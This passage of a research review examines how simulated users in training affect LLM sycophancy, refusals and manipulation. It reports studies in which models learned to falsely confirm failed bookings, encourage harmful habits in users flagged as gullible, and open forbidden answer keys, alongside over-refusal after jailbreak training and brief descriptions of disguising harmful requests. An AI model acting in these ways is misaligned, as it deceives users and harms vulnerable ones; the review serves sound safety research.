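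Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user always preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, again with wrong suggestions. For comparison, they trained copies on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer:

| Model | Before training | Trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | Trained on its own replies |
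|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 89.2% |

Training on the older model's replies made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training on its own replies hardly changed its accuracy. So adding users who push wrong answers does not help by itself, and poor replies to those users can make the model worse.

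The same steps can protect refusals. The researchers took harmful requests that a model refused and disguised them, for example as role-play or as one item in a long list of harmless requests. They kept the cases in which the disguise worked, between 830 and 1,330 per model, and trained the model to give its original refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these results:

| Test | Before training | Trained on an older Gemini's replies | Trained on its own replies |
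|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Harmful human-labelled jailbreaks answered (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| Harmless but alarming questions answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests in elaborate framing answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 87.5% | 73.1% |

The model became much safer but refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Those tests contain only 86 and 105 harmless requests, chosen because they look harmful, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. The older model's replies caused less over-refusal here, so fresh replies were not better in every way, possibly because the older Gemini was only one generation behind, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was far weaker than the models trained on its replies.

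The over-refusal is unsurprising because every disguised request in the training set ended in a refusal. The same was true of the WildJailbreak mixes that lacked harmless requests with the same framing. Irpan and colleagues left out such harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, but expect that including them would help.

The second method trains the model's internal activity to match between the end of the neutral message and the same words in the pressured one, without using a target reply. This raised Gemma 3 27B's rate of avoiding wrong suggestions to 80.1%, about the same as training on its own replies. Training can therefore reduce sycophancy by changing only how a model processes the user's turn. The method protected the model much less against jailbreaks, with 56.3% of the disguised ClearHarm requests still succeeding, compared with 11.0% after training on replies. However,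 the model then answered every harmless request in WildJailbreak.

Training a model to be consistent does not necessarily make it honest or safe. If the model answers the neutral question wrongly, the method teaches it to keep that wrong answer under pressure. The method could also make the model consistently unsafe if the model answers a harmful request when asked plainly, so the researchers kept only requests that it had refused.

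### Correcting the model's own replies under pressure

In ordinary consistency training, the model imitates a reply written in advance and never practises recovering from its own mistakes under pressure. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own reply to the pressured question. A frozen copy of the original model reads the neutral question and assigns a probability to each token of that reply. Training reduces the average of this difference:

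δₜ = log π(yₜ | pressured question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | neutral question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the user adds "THE ANSWER IS C" and the model writes C, which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the frozen copy gives C a probability of only 0.05, δ is 2.48 and training makes C less likely. If the model instead writes D, which it gave a probability of 0.3, and the frozen copy gives D a probability of 0.9, δ is −1.10 and training makes D more likely.

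Three models chose the wrong answer suggested by the user an average of 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on fixed replies and 8.1% after on-policy training. These figures understate the improvement, because the models chose the same wrong answers about 5 or 6% of the time even when nobody suggested them. The increase caused by the suggestion fell from an average of 9.7 percentage points to 5.5 with fixed replies and 2.4 with on-policy training.

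In one test, a user asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer and said a "leading expert" had picked one of the wrong ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose the expert's answer. The copy trained on fixed replies did the same. The on-policy copy gave the correct answer. All three versions apparently knew the fact, so they differed in whether they deferred to the user.

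Users always suggest a wrong answer in both Han and colleagues' data and Irpan and colleagues' data. A model could therefore learn to distrust anything a user suggests, and it would still score well on a test in which users are always wrong. The results show no sign of this, since a contrarian model would choose the suggested answer less often than it does without a suggestion, and these models still chose it slightly more often. A test with users who are right would check this more directly. Wei and colleagues reduce the risk from the start by including both users who are right and users who are wrong.

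On-policy training also protected refusals better than training on fixed replies did. The researchers trained an attacking model against each defended model. The attacks succeeded on at least 94% of test requests before defensive training and on at most 1.2% after on-policy training. For training on fixed replies, the paper's table gives success rates between 0 and 17%, although its text gives lower rates.

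The title's "minimal capability degradation" describes gpt-oss-20b better than Qwen3-8B. After jailbreak training on fixed replies, gpt-oss-20b's score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, whereas on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own replies, kept it at 88.4%. Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 57.4% with fixed replies and to 59.2% with on-policy training. On-policy training seems to reduce the capability lost in safety training, but it doesn't eliminate the loss.

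### Users who keep insisting

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger pressure than a single remark before the question. Models answered science questions, and then the user pushed a wrong answer. On ARC-Challenge, a fairly easy test, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 98% of its correct answers. The 32-billion-parameter version abandoned 15% and the 72-billion version 62%, so size alone did not make models firmer. QwQ-32B, a related model that reasons before answering, abandoned only 2%.

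Models gave in more often on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned 8% of its correct answers on the easier test and 67% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of this may be reasonable, since an unsure model has more reason to listen to someone who disagrees, but giving in is harder to defend when the user offers no evidence.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned open models on synthetic dialogues in which the user insists on a falsehood. In the target replies, the assistant reasons through the question, rejects the suggestion and restates the correct answer. A stronger model wrote this reasoning after being told the answer. The researchers report that the training made models significantly more resistant to such pressure without reducing their accuracy or their willingness to accept valid corrections. Because the training added both insistent users and carefully reasoned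 replies, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

A model could pass many sycophancy tests by never changing its answers, so it also matters whether it accepts corrections. Giving way whenever challenged is no better. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges offering no new answer made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. A model that gives way to "Are you sure?" is therefore not usefully rechecking its work.

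Longer dialogues are now appearing in training too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on conversations with five user turns. In one type, the user asks a question with a false premise and then pushes back four times. The model must choose between two options at every turn, and a coin flip decides which option is correct, so the model gains no advantage by always picking the same one. The forced choice makes scoring easy, but it doesn't show how such training affects the model's ordinary prose.

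Multiple-choice scores can miss failures that appear in written replies. *FIGS* (2026) tests models in 500 scenarios with a simulated user who adapts over ten turns, repeating requests, pushing back or steering towards a preferred answer. It scores sycophancy separately from whether the model shows a proportionate understanding of the user's feelings. Leading models either drifted slowly into sycophancy or became robotically detached. Training a model to ignore everything personal a user adds could encourage this detachment, though the studies of consistency training did not measure warmth.

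### Repeated rejection and insults

Some users reject an answer without suggesting another. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, including unsolvable number puzzles, and had a scripted user reject every attempt. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, such as despair or self-reproach. The score describes the text and doesn't settle whether a model feels anything.

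In conversations with seven rejections, over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs scored 5 or higher for frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply included "THIS is my last time with YOU. You WIN", with a row of crying emojis. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, frustration did not rise over the conversation. Seeing its own earlier replies also made Gemma more frustrated. About 80% of its replies to the puzzles reached a score of 5 by the fifth turn when it could see its earlier answers, compared with about 14% when they were hidden.

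Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration before dialogue training. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's training data, so they could not tell whether the users in that data, the replies or something else caused the increase.

To make Gemma's replies calmer, researchers added reassuring sentences to the user's messages and collected the calmest replies. They then deleted the reassurance from the messages and paired 280 of these replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. Nearly all the pairs came from the second or third turn, after the user had rejected at least one answer. Preference training on these pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to other kinds of questions, longer conversations, and users who were aggressive or sarcastic.

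Supervised fine-tuning on 650 dialogues with calm replies to users who rejected its answers did not reduce Gemma's frustration. Fine-tuning on a second set of replies, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. Both kinds of training made Gemma's replies longer, which may have left more room for emotional language. In this experiment, Gemma improved only when training also penalised frustrated replies to such users.

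A calm reply is also not necessarily an honest one. One of the preferred replies tells the user they are "absolutely" right to challenge the model, then works through a supposed solution that breaks the puzzle's rules. In another conversation, where users kept rejecting answers about a "De Monsa rule", Gemma 3 12B apologised and described the rule as part of American copyright law, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the rule and would not invent an answer. The frustration score is not designed to measure that difference. Preference training did not change Gemma 3 27B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but that test does not include a user who keeps objecting.

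*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured misconduct more directly in the same Gemma model. After up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral messages, the model had a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. The rate of misbehaviour was 0.49 after seven neutral messages and 0.65 after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. The results therefore give little reason to think that rejection made the model more willing to agree with falsehoods.

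### Steadier models without difficult users

Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school maths problems, narrated in a calm tone. They added 1,500 episodes in which it found and corrected a planted error. The training data they describe contain no users who are hostile or reject an answer. Even so, the training made Gemma's frustration rise 1.78 points less on the ten-point scale when users rejected its answers. This is evidence that developers can make a model react more calmly to difficult users by changing only the assistant's side of the data.

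The calm tone itself may not have been what helped, since neutral narration reduced the rise by 1.20 points and the difference was not significant. To check that the models had not merely learned to sound calmer, the researchers gave each one the original model's conversations, complete with seven rejections, and recorded what it did next. They also measured how much of any improvement was specific to rejection, by comparing it with the improvement after neutral conversations:

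| Fine-tuning | Change in misbehaviour after rejections | Part specific to rejection | Effect on correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error review | −18.5 points | −3.8 points | slightly better |
| Neutral narration with error review | −16.3 points | +2.0 points | about the same |
| Calm narration only | −11.7 points | +2.6 points | slightly worse |
| Training towards a joyful character | −29.2 points | −12.5 points | worse |
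| Documents presenting failure as normal | −39.1 points | −18.7 points | much worse |

The narrated solutions made the model behave better in general, but any improvement specific to rejection was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes. Both also made the model worse at correcting errors, possibly because a model that takes failure too lightly stops looking for its mistakes. The joyful version, for example, caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original.

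It is unclear why supervised fine-tuning worked here when it had failed for Soligo and colleagues on the same model. Only their dialogues included rejecting users, but the two datasets also differed in size, reply length and whether the problems had solutions, so the comparison can't show that rejecting users in the data did any harm. One warning sign is that Gemma expressed more negative emotion when Jhaveri and colleagues put 32 examples of calm replies to complaints into the prompt, without any training.

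Few studies seem to have fine-tuned a model on openly hostile or manipulative users and then measured its honesty. Jailbreak training includes manipulative users, but researchers use it to study refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured honesty, but their users insist without being abusive. Testing the effect of hostility on honesty would need only a small change to consistency training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same neutral questions and replies, adding an insult before each question for one copy and a polite remark for the other, and then test how each responds to false claims from new users. The persona selection model predicts that the first copy would learn more patience, but its prediction about honesty is less clear.

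## Experiments that vary what simulated users want

In consistency training, the target reply is the same whether or not the user would like it, so a user's remark never affects the model's score. Reinforcement learning can instead use a simulated user's reaction as the reward, so that what the user wants determines which replies training makes more probable. Researchers can then change what the user wants while keeping the starting model and training method the same.

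### Rewarding the assistant for pleasing the user

In each round of training, the assistant talks with simulated users, and the simulator rates how the person it plays feels about the conversation. The updated assistant then talks to new users.

Taking rewards directly from the simulated user appeals to developers because nobody has to write example replies or define a good conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a small assistant trained on conversations based on WildChat. These rewards led to higher satisfaction than scores from a separate judge, with much less computation. The risk is that some users are satisfied by things an honest assistant shouldn't give them.

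In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between the versions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the one the majority preferred. After this training, misleading or harmful content was more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. For example, disinformation in Qwen3-8B's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, although in Llama-3.1-8B's it fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

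A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, so users' words became training targets too. Its side effects were similar on average. The main experiments used the same audience throughout, so they can't show how the result depends on who the users are.

### A few users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did vary the users. They built four settings in which bad conduct could earn a good rating:

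| Setting | What pleased the user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | Claim the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Taking the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the dangers |
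| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In most settings, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up from the user and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The assistant, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and rarely misbehaved at first, except when giving advice on risks. It learned the behaviours in the table within a few rounds of training, and so did Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

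The booking setting tests honesty most directly. The user can't see the tool's error message, so if the assistant falsely confirms the booking, the user gives it a good rating before they can find out the truth.

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad conduct. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a therapist more highly for telling them a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Harmful encouragement could win over "gameable" users but not the others. The simulator received different rating instructions for each kind. The assistant also saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

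Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating almost everyone else properly. In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the therapist's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

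If the notes reveal who rewards encouragement, the reply a gameable user rewards most is the same whether such users are common or rare. A smaller share gives the model fewer chances to discover that reply but doesn't make it less rewarding, which may be why such a small minority was enough. The way the researchers selected conversations could also have helped. If they ranked all users together and gameable users gave the highest ratings, a 2% minority could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples, because those examples were only 6.25% of conversations.

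### How the model identified gameable users

The word "gullible" is an unusually clear signal that a user is gameable. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the cue that identified them. In one version, the notes described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned faster than it had with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

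Other versions had no notes. When the users' messages gave only subtle clues, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart in single exchanges but had no trouble in two-turn conversations. In the hardest version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model had to learn about each user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

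The 20% figure matters because it shows harmful behavior spreading to users who never rewarded it. Williams and colleagues expect this figure to depend on the share of gameable users, since a model that can't tell which kind of user it is talking to does best by choosing the behavior that earns the most reward on average.

### Safeguards that failed

The researchers first tried to prevent manipulation by mixing ordinary safety data, including Bai and colleagues' helpful and harmless comparisons, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve scores on public safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem had gone away.

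They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a generic instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this, although its instructions stated that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

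In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Checking individual replies is therefore a weak defence when users' ratings keep rewarding whatever gets past the check.

### Users who privately want validation

Even users who aren't gullible can reward the wrong thing. Someone describing a quarrel, for example, may want to hear that the other person was to blame. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method from the Chinese company Tencent for training empathetic assistants, includes such users. Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed story and a private goal for the conversation. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

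RLVER raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models at the time. However, the test uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, and it measures how the user feels at the end. A user who was in the wrong may feel best after being told they did nothing wrong.

The developers also tried a stricter simulator, which revealed less about its goal and responded well to only 33% of a fixed set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the standard one. Assistants trained with the stricter simulator scored lower, at 66.4 instead of 79.2 for the version that reasoned before replying and 19.8 instead of 61.7 for the version that replied directly. A weak model may have too few successes to learn from when users are too hard to please.

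RLVER's 500 training profiles cover eight private goals. In 66 profiles, the user wants agreement that they were not at fault, and in another 57 the user wants sincere praise for what they did. These two groups make up 24.6% of the profiles, the same share that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* gives for users who want validation.

In that study, researchers at Tsinghua University varied this share by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers among the simulated users. They trained one copy at 12% and three at each of the other shares. Each of the 100 training steps used 32 users, with a group of four conversations per user. Training made conversations more probable if they pleased the user more than the others in their group. The assistant never saw a user's goal in the main runs.

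The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault and the other half not. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A warm reply that also pointed out a fault usually didn't count.

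Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies without knowing which assistant had written them. Two people also labelled 150 replies. On the 132 where the two people agreed, the models matched them at least 96% of the time.

### More validation-seekers, more endorsement

Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.1 percentage points as measured by Qwen3.6, and by 4.4 as measured by Gemma-4, for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The three models trained without validation-seekers endorsed 34 to 36% of these posters, compared with 34% for the original model, so training on users' emotions did not by itself raise endorsement.

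Asking for honesty hardly helped. When the researchers added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to each post, training with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers still raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11.1 points, compared with 12.7 without the request. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from zero. The original model had also responded little to such requests, so training didn't remove a strong safeguard. But after training, people who explicitly asked for criticism received less of it because other users had rewarded reassurance.

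Runs with the same user mix varied considerably. Endorsement after honesty requests rose by 13.4 and 6.4 points in two runs at the 24.6% share, and by 10.6 and 20.9 points in two runs at 50%. The trend is clear across ten runs, but a developer couldn't accurately predict one model's behaviour from its user mix.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Distance from the original model.** Models trained with more validation-seekers also changed more overall, so perhaps any large change raises endorsement. The researchers compared models at the same KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's reply probabilities have moved from the original's. At a given distance, more validation-seekers still meant more endorsement. Without them, no model's endorsement moved by more than 3 points at any distance.
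- **The emotion score.** In other runs, a separate model rated each whole conversation without seeing the user's goal or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Moving from 0% to 50% validation-seekers still raised endorsement after honesty requests by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 with the emotion reward. This model did see how users reacted, so their private wishes could still influence its ratings.
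- **The wording and the judge.** Four new versions of the honesty request gave similar results. A third judge, which was more lenient, found a smaller rise of 1.1 points per 10 points of share.

These controls make this the strongest evidence so far that the mix of simulated users can change an assistant's values even when the instructions for scoring its replies stay the same.

The mix of goals also suggests why a minority of validation-seekers had so much influence. In the earlier example with two replies, endorsement won only once seekers exceeded one third of users, because everyone else preferred candour. In RLVER, only 132 of the 500 profiles clearly call for candour, because those users want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what happened. Most of the rest want things like empathy, a listener or practical advice, and may not mind being told they were right.

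If those users are roughly indifferent, seekers make up 48% of the users whose goals favour one reply or the other. This could explain why endorsement rose even at RLVER's default share.

It doesn't explain why endorsement didn't fall when the seekers were removed. About 35% of the remaining users would have wanted reflection or criticism, if the other goals kept their original proportions. The researchers report that the assistant rarely challenged users during training, so there were few challenges to reward. Adding users who want honest criticism may therefore do little unless the assistant sometimes offers it.

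### Separating judgement from willingness to endorse

A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling who is at fault. It might also judge fault as well as before but have a lower threshold for endorsing anyone. Signal-detection theory, a framework for studying decisions under uncertainty, can distinguish these two explanations.

Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

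d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, discrimination, is larger when the model treats the two groups more differently. The second, the criterion, is the threshold for endorsement, so a lower value means the model endorses more readily.

The original Qwen model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault posters. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, d′ is 0.69 and c is about 0.07. According to Qwen3.6's labels, adding 50 percentage points of validation-seekers lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. That gives a c of −0.39 and a d′ of 0.81. To turn these back into shares, let Φ be the reverse of z:

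H = Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.795) ≈ 0.79

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.015) ≈ 0.49

The second result agrees with the earlier trend, because five increases of 3.1 points take 34% to 49.5%. The last row below shows what would have happened if the model had endorsed just as many at-fault posters without becoming more generous to the others:

| | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
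| Original model | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| With 50% validation-seekers | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Hypothetical loss of discrimination | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.13 |

The measured change is a shift in the model's threshold for endorsing posters. Given 500 posts by people at fault and 500 by people not at fault, the model would wrongly endorse 75 more of the first group and rightly endorse 90 more of the second. If endorsement counts as a verdict of no fault and any other response as a verdict of fault, its accuracy would rise slightly, from 63.5% to 65%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the training had helped.

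With Gemma-4's labels, c falls more, by 0.69, and the rise in d′ is too small to distinguish from zero. Both judges' labels therefore indicate a lower bar, but the evidence that discrimination improved is weaker. The calculation also assumes that the model's evidence about each group follows a bell curve of the same width, which can't be checked with only one pair of endorsement rates per model.

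Given this distinction, teaching the model to recognise fault better would not necessarily raise its threshold for endorsement again. The researchers tried penalising endorsement during training, but the results varied widely between runs. In one case, a penalty reduced endorsement on conversations like those in training but increased it for Reddit posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers suggest auditing the mix of simulated users or adding users who reward the assistant for challenging them, though they didn't test the second remedy.

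### Why one study found targeting and the other a threshold shift

Williams and colleagues' model mostly harmed only the users who rewarded it, while the model trained on hidden validation-seekers became more lenient with everyone. To test whether the visibility of users' goals explains the difference, the Tsinghua researchers repeated the training with 24.6% validation-seekers and revealed each user's goal, in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's first message in others.

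The assistant then learned to target its validation at posters who said they wanted it. It endorsed these posters at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated another goal, it endorsed those at fault 5 to 31 percentage points less often than the original model did, according to Qwen3.6. Some leniency still spread to posters who asked for honesty, but it raised their endorsement rate by only about 3 points, compared with 11 in the runs with hidden goals.

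In the hidden-goal runs, users' opening messages gave the assistant little information about their goals. A classifier that tried to identify the goals from these messages achieved a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. During training, the assistant's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, even though these users didn't want endorsement. Hidden-context theory predicts this for a learner that can't tell its users apart. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a different approach and reach a compatible result, that weak reward training increases agreement when agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones.

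Visibility also explains why the share of users matters differently in the two studies. With clear cues, a 2% minority can teach the model to manipulate that minority almost completely. When users' goals are hidden, the harm spreads over more people but is weaker for each. If the trend for hidden goals holds at such low shares, 2% hidden validation-seekers would raise endorsement of at-fault posters by less than one point.

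Williams and colleagues' experiment with identical openings falls between these cases. Their model learned something about each user during the conversation, so it partly targeted gameable users and partly treated the others as gameable. Because the Reddit test gives an assistant only one message to answer, it can't show whether an assistant trained with hidden goals would become more selective as a conversation went on. However, the rise among users who wanted reflection suggests that the assistant didn't learn to tell users apart well.

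Williams and colleagues' model learned to target people by their favourite colour, but when the Tsinghua researchers marked each kind of user with an arbitrary tag, their assistant did not learn to target users by tag. They tried this only once, and in that run the assistant learned a different way to earn reward. The two studies also used different training methods, simulators and mixes of users. A cue may therefore need to be easy to learn as well as visible, but it is unclear what makes a cue easy to learn.

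Targeting doesn't solve the threshold shift. It better protects people who want candour, but it gives validation-seekers almost unconditional approval, even when they are at fault. In neither case did the model's endorsements track fault better than the original model's. Most real users also don't say they want to hear they were right.

### Standard tests and released models

Neither kind of harm shows up reliably in common benchmarks. Even after training in which every user rewarded bad conduct, Williams and colleagues' models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the remaining differences disappeared. Tests are unlikely to detect manipulation if they don't contain the cues that trigger it.

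A threshold shift affects everyone, but two benchmarks did not clearly detect it. The Qwen models trained with hidden goals stayed within about 4 points of the original on SycophancyEval, a standard set of tests of whether a model gives in to users' opinions, even though their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, they scored between 48 and 58, and the scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers.

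A third benchmark, ELEPHANT, supplied the Reddit posts and includes a measure of validation. It also failed to detect the change, because it counted most warm replies as validating even when they pointed out the poster's fault. A test can detect the change only if it separates people who are at fault from those who are not.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER models with simulated users who gaslit the assistant, escalated, or pressed for unconditional validation. The best RLVER model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. However, the training did not measurably improve how well the models tracked users' emotional states. The study also does not test whether the models endorse users who are at fault, so a model could score well and still endorse such users more readily than an untrained model would.

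The Tsinghua researchers also examined empathetic models that other groups had released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their original versions did, according to both judges. The largest rise was in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%. One RLVER model rose by only 3 to 6 points. The researchers had predicted that this model and MINT-4B would both show the effect, but MINT-4B did not show it when judged by Qwen3.6 and barely did when judged by Gemma-4.

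These comparisons can't establish that the users caused the change, because the released models differ from their originals in data, reward and training method. MINT-4B, for instance, learned from a separate empathy score instead of users' reactions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B with an empathy-focused reward, which raised the model's score on a counselling test from 3.59 to 3.92 but didn't correct its sycophancy. Only the runs that vary the share of validation-seeking users separate the users' effect from that of training for empathy.

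### How far the results extend

The controlled evidence for a threshold shift comes from small models and one kind of conversation. The researchers repeated one condition with Llama-3.1-8B, and training with 50% validation-seekers raised endorsement after honesty requests by 18 to 22 points. But endorsement also rose by 6 points in one Llama model trained without validation-seekers, so the evidence for no change at 0% is stronger for Qwen. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English, which suggests that the change carries over between languages. Nobody has shown that it carries over to medical questions, code review or factual questions.

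Qwen already endorsed about a third of at-fault posters before this training began, so validation-seekers were also not the original source of the behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly in the first training on ordinary text and in supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. That is compatible with a threshold shift, which changes how often a model shows a behaviour it already has.

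All the runs with different shares of validation-seekers used simulators from one family, Qwen3.6. The effect depends on how much more reward the simulated seekers give for validation than for other replies. A simulator that exaggerates this difference would exaggerate the harm, while one whose users like any friendly reply could hide it.

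## Simulated users compared with real ones

The threshold shift appeared in assistants trained with simulated users, so its size in practice depends on how closely those users resemble real ones. Several studies have compared the two, and a few have trained assistants with different simulators to see which works best. Most of these studies measured the quality of the assistant's work and provide much less evidence about its honesty or refusals.

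### Three kinds of simulator

The easiest way to simulate a user is to prompt an ordinary assistant to play one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used a typical prompt, taken from earlier work. The prompt contains a goal and instructions to put in little effort, make occasional mistakes and leave early demands vague.

Developers can partly control the mix of simulated users by adding a persona to the prompt. In the same study, each conversation used a randomly chosen description. One user is impatient, skips pleasantries and answers clarifying questions with "just guess". Another mistypes about one word in five, and a third wanders off the subject or asks the assistant to check a mailbox it can't open.

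A persona mostly changes the aspects of a simulated user's writing that its description covers. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a model rewrite 800 user messages with personas in different formats. A judge model found the persona's style in 3.1% of rewrites made without a persona, 5.5% of those made with a biography of about 13 words, and 69.2% of those made with a 280-word profile that also described punctuation, typing errors and verbal habits. Doan and colleagues generated 743,010 of these longer profiles. They chose occupations independently of regions because their models had tended to make Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers. The resulting messages still overdid some habits and used emoji more often than real users do.

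The third method is to fine-tune a model on real user turns. Naous and colleagues did this with 343,951 conversations from WildChat, training their simulator, UserLM, to write each user message and to produce a special token where the real user had stopped. A conversation with two user messages therefore gave three training examples, one for each message and one for the special token. Fine-tuning a model with no dialogue training worked better than fine-tuning an assistant.

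Fine-tuned simulators wander from the task or end the conversation before conveying all of it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying the whole task and for fooling a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones. When the classifier stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

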